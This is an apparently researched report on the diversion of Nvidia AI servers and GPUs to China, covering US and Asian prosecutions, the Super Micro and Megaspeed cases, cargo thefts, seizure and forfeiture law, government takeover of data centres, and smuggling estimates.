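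CRN, a trade publication for computer resellers, adds that BIS received an anonymous tip in early 2024 with screenshots of the emails. Its figures for the orders differ. It reports a $61.8 million purchase order from December 2023 for 232 servers, which may have been part of the larger order, and describes the April request as 500 GPUs rather than 500 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, 500 servers would contain 4,000 GPUs.

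CRN infers from a model number that the manufacturer was Super Micro. Super Micro faces no charges in this case, but one of its co-founders is a defendant in a separate case, which the Justice Department announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well" and that the buyers did not receive GPUs from the company. That fairly describes the case as alleged, since two companies asked questions, the manufacturer refunded the deposit, and a second attempt failed. But the problem was unusually easy to see because the buyers had copied a man affiliated with a Chinese company into a compliance discussion.

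In response to the Houston case, an Nvidia spokesperson said that even second-hand sales of older products face strict scrutiny, Axios' *DOJ* reports, and promised to work with the government and customers to prevent second-hand smuggling. But the Houston company allegedly bought $60 million of GPUs from a large technology company's distribution centre, which looks like an ordinary first sale and is harder for Nvidia to explain. Nvidia's checks may work well on the orders it receives and still miss what happens after a distributor sells to a small American firm.

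### Charges in Taiwan and Singapore

Prosecutors in Asia have also brought cases, though fewer details are public. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU. According to EconoTimes, 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. If each held eight GPUs, those 74 would contain 592 B300s. EconoTimes does not give the value of the other 56 servers or report whether they were stopped or were still waiting to move.

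In November 2026 Singapore charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Its headline identifies the defendant as a Chinese national and describes the servers as smuggled, but the article refers only to questionable purchases of servers that may contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia was meanwhile investigating imports by a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of a separate controversy. The 917 servers are therefore only under suspicion, and it is too early to convert that figure into a number of GPUs delivered to China.

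### Where the schemes came apart

| Case | Where the goods left the declared path | What exposed the scheme | Did the goods reach China? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | After export to Malaysia or Thailand | Not public | 400 A100s allegedly did; agents stopped the H100 systems and 50 H200s | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston (Hao Global and others) | False labels and papers in the US, then transit through Singapore and Malaysia | False shipping data; a logistics company's information | Some did; agents seized others | Hsu and company pleaded guilty; trial of Gong and Yuan postponed, June 2026 |
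| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | At forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments that did not match the export records | Allegedly, over nearly three years | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Planned sale through Thailand | At the order stage, with a false end user | An email, a tip and a failed customer check | No | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| EarthMade (Greg Lui) | After export to Malaysia or Singapore | Not public | Allegedly | Lui arrested, October 2026 |
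| Taiwan | Not public | Not public | 74 of 130 servers allegedly did | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Singapore | Not public | Not public | Not established | One more executive charged, November 2026 |

The planned sale through Thailand is the only one of the five American cases in which every order failed before shipment. It is also the only one in which the manufacturer knew it was selling for export, because its supposed customer was foreign. In the other four, the first seller's customer was an American company. One case cannot prove that this made the difference, but the rules give reason to expect it, because a distributor selling within the United States has no export declaration to complete and less reason to ask where the goods will go next.

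The table also shows that the export paperwork alone rarely exposed a scheme. It did in Atlanta, because the description of the goods was wrong. The ALX case depended on comparing export records with payments, and the New Jersey seizure depended on what a warehouse operator told agents. A customs officer looking at a single declaration would not have had the payment records or the operator's account.

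### Problems in court

The government's change of policy on China has affected the Houston trial. In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Many of the GPUs in the case were H200s. One defendant's lawyers argued that records of the president's discussions might help prove their client's innocence, and in early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material.

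Prosecutors replied that the records were privileged and that nobody had a licence for the exports in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge had indicated that refusing to produce the records could lead to dismissal. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, he withdrew the demand but delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). A later change of policy does not make an earlier unlicensed export legal, but it may make the case harder to present to a jury. One former national security prosecutor told Bloomberg that the government was sending "mixed messages" about the importance of the controls.

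That dispute was about which records the defence could see. EconoTimes reviewed five US prosecutions and mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of them, but it does not name the case or describe the evidence. The Houston order does not fit that description, so there is no good basis for linking the ruling to Houston or to any other defendant. EconoTimes also mentions guilty pleas and judgments across the five cases, which suggests that some of the older cases have progressed since prosecutors announced them.

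### Why the court record is incomplete

Court cases are good evidence of how particular schemes worked because investigators can compare bank transfers with shipping records and read the defendants' messages, which outside researchers can rarely do. Hsu's guilty plea is stronger evidence than a complaint, which only has to show probable cause and gives the prosecution's version of events.

Prosecutions are poor evidence of how common diversion is, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes that someone discovers. Ten prosecutions would imply twenty schemes if investigators find half of them, but five hundred if they find one in fifty, and the case files don't show which rate is closer.

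Prosecutions cover only the schemes that were caught, many of them late. ALX allegedly operated for almost three years before the arrests, and the Tampa group had already delivered 400 GPUs. An undiscovered scheme would appear in official data as normal exports to Southeast Asia.

The discovered cases are probably not typical of the undiscovered ones either. Investigators are more likely to catch people who leave incriminating messages or whose payments obviously do not match their customers. American prosecutors also have better access to suspects, warehouses and bank records in the United States than abroad, which may largely explain why five of these seven cases are American. Most diversion could still happen elsewhere, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and a server assembled in Asia could go to China without passing through an American warehouse.

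Prosecutions also lag behind the trade. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, almost two years before the arrest, and more than two years passed between the first Thai order and the charges. The Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles cases involve A100s, H100s and H200s, but smugglers may also be getting newer chips, since the Taiwanese case already involves B300s.

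## How can servers be diverted after delivery to a data centre?

In most of the schemes above, the company named on the paperwork was a shell or a freight forwarder with no use for GPUs. In two linked cases, the alleged diversion involves real customers that received real servers.

In one case, prosecutors allege that a customer of the American server maker Super Micro sent the company's servers on to China and filled a warehouse with replicas to show inspectors. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's GPUs. On 8 December 2026, a new indictment in the Super Micro case connected the two by naming Megaspeed as one of the customers behind the orders.

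### The orders from Company-1

The first indictment became public on 19 March 2026. The Justice Department accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer, of conspiring with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

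Prosecutors call the customer Company-1 and say it is in Southeast Asia. Liaw and Chang allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required licence.

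The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for diversion in any other period. News reports often give the value of the diverted hardware as $2.5 billion, but that is roughly what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. At $281,000 each, the price in one of the EarthMade transactions, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or roughly 14,500 GPUs at eight per server. An FBI official quoted in the department's announcement refers to "hundreds of servers", which would fit $510 million only if they cost more than $510,000 each on average.

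*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors' allegation that, during one inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense".

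If Super Micro was also the manufacturer in the planned sale through Thailand, as CRN infers, the company turned away one group of buyers in 2024 and allegedly supplied servers for a much larger diversion in the same period. One difference is that a co-founder with a seat on the board wanted the second customer's orders to go through. It is harder for a compliance team to overrule a senior colleague who brings in billions of dollars of sales than to refuse a stranger.

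### Replicas in the warehouse

The Justice Department alleges in the indictment that when people came to look for the servers, the defendants put out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the manufacturer's machines, at the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. The department's announcement includes photographs of replicas in a rented warehouse, taken in connection with an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer. The department gives the location only as Southeast Asia, while Asia Times reports that the warehouse was in Thailand.

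Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification, a Commerce Department visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unboxed the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

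The Justice Department describes the December preparations as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether they fooled the officer. Prosecutors filed charges about three months later. Any protection the replicas gave the scheme was therefore short, but it may have been long enough, since the $510 million worth of servers had left by mid-May 2025, about three months before the August audit and seven before the government's visit.

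Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March 2026 that the three accused had deceived the company, which cut ties with them. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with help from a law firm and a consultancy. Fortune (2026) reports that the investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company released few details of what the investigators examined.

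### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on Thursday 8 October 2026. The plea became public in a court filing the next day, which seems to be why some reports give a different date (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with three. He pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

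By pleading guilty, Sun admitted the central allegation, that people conspired to send these servers to China illegally. The plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and can dispute Sun's version at trial. The plea also does not confirm every detail in the indictment, such as the number of replicas or the full $2.5 billion.

Even the scheme's starting date is uncertain. Freifeld's first report for Reuters put it around 2024, but the fuller Reuters report that AsiaOne carried the next day put it around October 2023.

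### Megaspeed before the indictment

Megaspeed is harder to judge than Company-1 because a cloud company has good reasons to own many GPUs. Until the rule of November 2026, it could also generally rent them to Chinese customers without breaking US law. Large purchases and Chinese customers are therefore consistent with an honest business. Investigators need to determine whether GPUs bought by or for Megaspeed went to China.

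Megaspeed's purchases were large enough to attract attention. In October 2025 The New York Times published an article about the company and its chief executive with "Billions in Sales" in the headline. The US inquiry had already begun in 2024, according to *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive at the time.

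Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told a House inquiry under oath that when Nvidia's staff visited a site in Malaysia, they learned that they could not open the crates. Teter then put Megaspeed on Nvidia's internal no-sell list, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), which reviewed the transcript. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators the same reason for blacklisting Megaspeed, according to Forlini's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026).

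The date of that decision is in dispute. The Commerce and Justice departments say Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, the month US officials inspected it. Teter was "certain" that it happened in October and unsure whether anything had happened earlier. An informal stop in June and a formal listing in October would fit both accounts. But if Nvidia did nothing until October, Megaspeed remained an eligible customer for about four months after the inspection.

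Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and describes its business as lawful. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November. BIS will probably refuse any licence that Megaspeed now seeks for US exports. Listing requires only that BIS considers a company a risk, so it is not a finding of guilt. For Megaspeed, BIS cited a risk of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred.

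Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the day after the listing that his government was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, and was still in discussions with the United States. The authorities had earlier investigated the former chief executive over possibly inaccurate declarations, found insufficient evidence of an offence and issued a stern warning. A company could be cleared in Singapore and still face charges in New York for unlicensed re-exports. Malaysia, where Nvidia's staff saw the crates, is separately investigating imports by a Megaspeed subsidiary.

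### Who supervised sales at Nvidia

Congress questioned Nvidia's leaders in early December 2026, partly to find out who was supposed to notice a customer like Megaspeed. Huang said Teter was ultimately responsible for export compliance. Teter called it "a team and companywide effort". The trade-compliance team reported to him, but he agreed with a lawmaker's summary that no single person had been in charge.

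The two men also differ on when Huang learned of the block. Teter says he told Huang about it "right away" and that Huang accepted it. A day earlier, Huang had told the House committees that he did not know until "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang later told senators that he had heard of the block from Teter but learned the reason only between the two hearings. Sharpe Research points out that Teter never explicitly says he gave Huang the reason and twice cited legal privilege, so the transcript does not show whether he did.

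It matters who knew what because Megaspeed was not a routine account. Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 11 November 2026, in part because of his ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. Nvidia has since told the US securities regulator that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", but it was listing weaknesses in its financial reporting, so the statement is at most indirect evidence about its export checks.

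Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, said the company had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). The earliest internal concern about diversion to China that he could recall "probably" involved Super Micro too. He tentatively dated it to 2025 and did not think it was the Liaw case. If his memory is right, he first heard such a concern nearly a year or more after US authorities say the diversion through Company-1 began.

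Huang told senators that the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. That describes Company-1's alleged buyers fairly well, since Nvidia sold GPUs to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, which passed them on. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, a customer that Nvidia knew and visited. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

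### The indictment of December 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports charges against a fourth person in the Super Micro case. The superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, accuses Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, of conspiring with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. According to Oreskovic, this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

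Shao owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers, arranged their transport to China and used his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that those customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

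The new allegations show how a customer refused by a server maker might keep buying through another company. The server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers for Shao, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At eight GPUs per server, the order would have included more than 8,000 GPUs.

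Prosecutors say that in July 2025 Liaw told Shao the manufacturer was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Those servers would hold 2,048 GPUs, as many as DeepSeek's V3 cluster. Inquisitr does not report whether the manufacturer filled either order.

If the February date is correct, a leading server maker stopped selling to Megaspeed at least three months before Nvidia did, and perhaps seven. Nvidia either did not know of the hold or did not treat it as a reason to stop. A no-sell list covers only the names on it, so neither company's list would have blocked an order from a Japanese firm unless someone asked whom that firm was buying for. The person best placed to ask at the server maker was allegedly helping to hide that information.

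The $2.5 billion figure also appears in accounts of this indictment. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as the combined value of the servers for Megaspeed and other customers, so it is not a measure of Megaspeed's share. The table shows each party's position on 8 December 2026.

| Party | Alleged or actual role | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
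| Liaw | Super Micro co-founder; allegedly steered orders | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Former manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office; allegedly obstructed audits | Fugitive; has not appeared in court |
| Sun | Broker; allegedly prepared replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts |
| Shao | Allegedly paid for servers and arranged transport | Fugitive, believed to be in China |
| Super Micro | Made the servers | Not a defendant; says its staff deceived it |
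| Megaspeed | Allegedly a hidden customer | Not a defendant; on the Entity List; denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia | Made the GPUs | Not accused |

Oreskovic also cites a New York Times report, based on US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Beijing has denied a related claim about the former chief executive. Even if the report is accurate, such contact would not show where any GPUs went.

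### What delivery records and labels can prove

A delivery record does not show that servers stayed where they were delivered. Suppose 100 servers reach a data centre in Malaysia on 3 March, and the air waybill, warehouse receipt and customer's signature are all genuine. If a lorry takes the servers away on 4 March, those documents are still accurate, so investigators would find no forgery to expose. In the Company-1 case, the allegedly false claim was that the company would use the servers itself.

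Most data centres are not required to keep the inventory log that would fill this gap, so the servers have to be inspected in person. An inspector typically compares a list of serial numbers from the exporter with the numbers on the machines or their boxes. This works well when a careless owner has lost track of equipment, but it is less reliable against deliberate deception because serial number stickers can be removed.

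Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the alleged replicas, since they did not work. Checking 1,000 stickers instead of 50 does not solve the problem, because a replica with the right sticker passes every time.

Sealed boxes are themselves a warning sign. A server in a crate earns nothing and loses value as faster models appear, and at $281,000 each, 1,000 idle servers would tie up $281 million. Both cases involve boxes where one would expect running servers. There can be innocent explanations, such as a data centre still waiting for electricity or cooling, and the alleged false leases suggest that Super Micro's compliance team was asking about this. If a customer refuses to open its crates, the seller has a good reason to stop supplying it, but still doesn't know what is inside.

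Even a thorough inspection shows only where the servers are on the day of the visit. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed, for example, could have accounted for every GPU on the premises without showing whether they were still there in July.

In Megaspeed's promised census, the law firm can compare the GPUs the company holds with those it has bought. A complete match would be strong evidence that Megaspeed still has what it purchased, provided that the counters test the machines as well as read the labels. But prosecutors now allege that others ordered servers for Megaspeed and its customers in different companies' names. Those servers would not be in Megaspeed's purchase records, so the count could match even if the allegation is true.

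## When can computing hardware be stolen or seized?

The suppliers in the cases above sold their servers willingly, but hardware can also be taken without its holder's consent. Thieves steal it from trucks and warehouses, officials confiscate it on its way abroad, and a government can take over a data centre in its own territory.

### Thefts from trucks and warehouses

On 29 August 2026, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. It drove south, stopped several times for hours, and disappeared in San Bernardino County. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, reports that police are treating the case as grand theft but have not confirmed the $11.4 million value or said what was on the pallets. If that value is right and the pallets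 held eight-GPU servers at $281,000 each, the price in one of the EarthMade transactions, the shipment contained about 40 servers with 320 GPUs in total.

The truck arrived on schedule, which fits a "fictitious pickup", where criminals obtain a load by deception. However, investigators have not established that anyone impersonated a carrier. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), citing the cargo-crime database CargoNet, reports that such pickups rose from 18% to roughly 25% of cargo thefts in the third quarter of 2026.

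Thieves also target networking equipment. In April 2026, thieves allegedly stole 34,560 optical transceiver cables, which carry data between machines as light, and 96 switch modules being shipped from Mississippi to Texas. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) also relays a freight security consultant's account of two California thefts in which other drivers hit the escort cars following the trucks, and the trucks drove on and never arrived. Wired, which first published the account, could not verify it, though two other industry sources had heard of such attacks.

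The largest load in the table is only partly AI hardware. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes it as a mixture of semiconductors and Apple products.

| Date and place | Goods | Reported value | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Fremont and Union City, California | Nvidia products, in burglaries | Over $7.5 million | Police investigated | Brink |
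| July 2025, Reno, Nevada | Semiconductors and Apple products | About $15 million | Police found the trailer empty two weeks later | Rogelberg |
| June 2026, California | Eight pallets of switches made for Meta | $550,000 | Police recovered them | TechSpot |
| June 2026, near Chicago | Data-centre equipment taken in Florida | About $1 million | Police recovered it | Rogelberg |
| August 2026, Oakland, California | Six pallets of Nvidia hardware | $11.4 million | No arrests or recovery announced by 9 November | Brink |

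None of these thefts was from a working data centre. Cargo thieves in general most often targeted warehouses and distribution centres, followed by truck stops. A server in transit is already boxed on a pallet, and the driver may be the only person watching it for a few hours.

The average cargo theft is getting larger. CargoNet counted 2,072 incidents across all types of cargo in the first nine months of 2026, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose 39% to $718.9 million. Food and drink remained the most frequently stolen category, and computers and accessories accounted for 20 incidents in the third quarter. But thefts worth $1 million or more rose from nine to 19, and many of those involved electronics or data-centre materials.

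Where the stolen hardware goes is less clear. David Warrick of Overhaul, a supply-chain security firm, told Rogelberg that international syndicates smuggle it to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. He may be right, but for none of the thefts in the table is there evidence that the goods reached a foreign buyer. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, points out that specialised data-centre equipment is probably hard to sell. A graphics card that fits an ordinary workstation has far more potential buyers than a pallet of switches made for Meta.

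Paperwork fraud moves much more hardware than theft does. Overhaul has recorded just over $150 million in stolen AI equipment since it began counting, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*. Hsu's Houston network alone exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of GPUs, and prosecutors valued the servers that left through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025 at $510 million. Fraud can move more because a fraudulent customer can keep ordering, whereas a thief usually gets one load. Thieves may also take the wrong cargo. In September 2026 a gang in Fremont stole two trailers, one with Nvidia's name on it, from a self-driving truck company and found 40,000 pounds of sand, which the company used as test weight.

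### How the United States takes a shipment

US officials can stop a suspected illegal export before a court has found anyone guilty. The process has three stages, each requiring stronger grounds than the last.

Customs officers and BIS agents can detain a shipment at a port or airport while they find out what it is and whether it needs a licence. They release the goods if the export turns out to be lawful. Customs officers may open outbound cargo there without a warrant. Away from the border, agents generally need a warrant or the consent of whoever controls the building.

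To seize goods, officers need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone is exporting the goods illegally or intends to. This is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The main statute, from 1917, also lets officers seize the vehicle or aircraft carrying the goods. The owner loses possession but still has a legal claim to the property.

Forfeiture ends that claim and makes the government the owner. For goods worth up to $500,000, an agency can usually complete a forfeiture without going to court if it gives notice and nobody objects. Two servers at $281,000 each would exceed that limit, so GPU cases generally go before a judge.

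In a civil forfeiture, the government sues the goods themselves and does not need a criminal conviction. The defendants in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture In Rem* (2026), for example, are two shipping containers of training equipment for military crews. The government must normally prove that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture, but Congress exempted cases under the customs laws and the 1917 statute from that requirement. In those cases the government need only show probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the goods should not be forfeited.

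Criminal forfeiture is part of the sentence after a conviction under the export-control law. The court can take the goods, the property used in the crime and the proceeds. Other people who claim some of it can then make their case to the judge, which protects, for instance, a lender with a genuine claim on the servers.

The government can keep forfeited hardware for its own use, sell it or destroy it. It can sell GPUs to an American buyer without an export licence. Because GPUs lose value quickly, a judge can order a sale before the case ends and have the money held in place of the hardware.

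### Detention and seizure in Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston investigation went through the early stages twice. Hsu's $55.6 million order from Lenovo was to begin with 32 baseboards, and BIS agents detained the shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, according to The Wire China. At the order's average price, the 32 baseboards, with 256 GPUs, would be worth about $5.9 million. Hsu had told Lenovo that the baseboards were for an AI company in Thailand.

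Agents removed the GPUs from the New Jersey warehouse in May. The smugglers still thought a thief had the GPUs, and they paid the $1 million they had offered into a government-controlled bank account. They then sent three articulated lorries to collect the goods, and agents openly detained the shipment.

The Justice Department's total of more than $50 million in seizures includes cash, so the hardware may be worth less. The department's press release reports no forfeiture. Prosecutors could base a forfeiture on the conviction from Hsu's guilty plea, but it may not cover everything in the warehouse, because some pallets came from a separate vendor in Massachusetts. The government could seek forfeiture of those pallets by suing the goods directly or by convicting someone else who had an interest in them.

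### Confiscation in China and along the route

A GPU smuggled past US enforcement can still be lost at a Chinese port, where customs officers may stop it under China's own import rules. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check for Nvidia chips. Beijing wanted companies to stop buying models that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the checks later widened to advanced chips that had entered the country in breach of US controls.

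A country can tie up far more hardware by refusing it entry than by confiscating it. If the reported 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, they would be worth about $13.8 billion at $23,000 each. The owners still have title to the chips, but US re-export rules limit where else they can send them.

A transit country needs grounds in its own law to stop a shipment. Malaysia has had such grounds since July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export, transship or carry advanced American AI chips through the country. Singapore's government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and it has relied on fraud law instead. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use their products, but its law minister said the servers had already gone on to Malaysia. Goods may spend only days in a transit country, so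 officials usually need a tip before the shipment leaves.

### When a government takes a data centre

Requisition is the compulsory taking of property for public use, often temporarily and in an emergency. Expropriation is the permanent taking of ownership. International law allows a state to expropriate foreign-owned property on its territory if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, by a fair procedure and with compensation. Even a lawful expropriation could leave the owner without the computing power it had planned to use.

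A government may not need to own computing hardware to control it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. A government could use a similar order to make a data centre reserve its GPUs for the army without changing who owns them.

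In wartime, many countries can also freeze or take enemy-owned property, and a country at war may requisition neutral property on its territory if it pays. An occupying army has less freedom on paper. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid it to confiscate private property but let it requisition what it needs locally if it pays. It may also seize private equipment for transmitting news, but must return it and pay compensation when peace is made. Lawyers could disagree about whether a GPU cluster counts as such equipment.

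An owner can sue in the host country's courts, claim on insurance or, if an investment treaty applies, take the government to international arbitration. The United States has such agreements with Bahrain and Singapore but not with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. None of these remedies is likely to return the machines quickly.

Owners of seized equipment may wait years for compensation, as companies that leased aircraft to Russian airlines did. In March 2022 Russia allowed its airlines to re-register foreign-owned planes, and leasing companies lost access to more than 400 aircraft worth about $10 billion. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that insurers had to pay for such losses. Russian airlines kept flying the planes in the meantime, although Boeing and Airbus had withdrawn parts and support.

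The United States could also impose sanctions, put the new operator on the Entity List and refuse licences for further chips. Taking over a data centre would usually be an in-country transfer under the EAR, and it could violate the original licence. These penalties deter a government that wants the next generation of GPUs, but they have much less effect on one that has already broken with the United States or is fighting for survival.

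### Data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell-generation GB300s to each of two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Even at $23,000 apiece, a low price for that generation, each allocation would be worth about $800 million, more than 50 times the value of the Reno load.

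Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so either government could probably redirect the GPUs without issuing a decree to expropriate them. If it gave them to an unauthorised user, outsiders might take longer to notice than if soldiers arrived at an American company's building. Many data centres in Malaysia serve or belong to foreign companies, so a seizure there would be more visible and would affect more than one foreign government.

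Damaging a data centre deprives its owner of computing power without giving the attacker any, and an enemy may prefer this to seizing the hardware. During Iran's attacks on Gulf states in March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

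### Value, warning and later use

| | Hardware at stake | Warning | Can the taker use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Up to about $15 million per load in these cases | None | Yes, but most thieves need a buyer |
| US seizure | More than $30 million in the New Jersey action | None, by design | Yes, after forfeiture, as the lawful owner |
| Taking by a host state | About $800 million or more for a 35,000-GPU site | Perhaps weeks of political tension | Yes, if staff, power and spare parts hold out |

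A warning would do little to help the owner of a large site keep its hardware. In 72-GPU racks, 35,000 GPUs fill about 490 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, and nobody could remove them in a few days against the host government's wishes. The owner could still delete its data and model weights remotely. The government would then have to run the machines without those models or Nvidia's repairs.

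A thief gets less hardware than a host government could seize and has a harder time using it. Forty stolen servers need a building with enough power and cooling, and the victim can give the serial numbers to the police and Nvidia. For most thieves, the hardware is therefore worth only its resale price, while a host government already controls a site where the machines are running.

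## How much hardware has been diverted?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips with the computing power of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100s into China. Nobody has counted them, so researchers estimate the total by combining court cases, press reports and sellers' advertisements with assumptions about what those sources miss. The published ranges are therefore wide.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the early estimates. CNAS (2023) forecast that up to about 4% of the world's AI chips could reach China illegally in 2025. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

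Two newer estimates, both from April 2026, cover the period to the end of 2025. They are Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Both express compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
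|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
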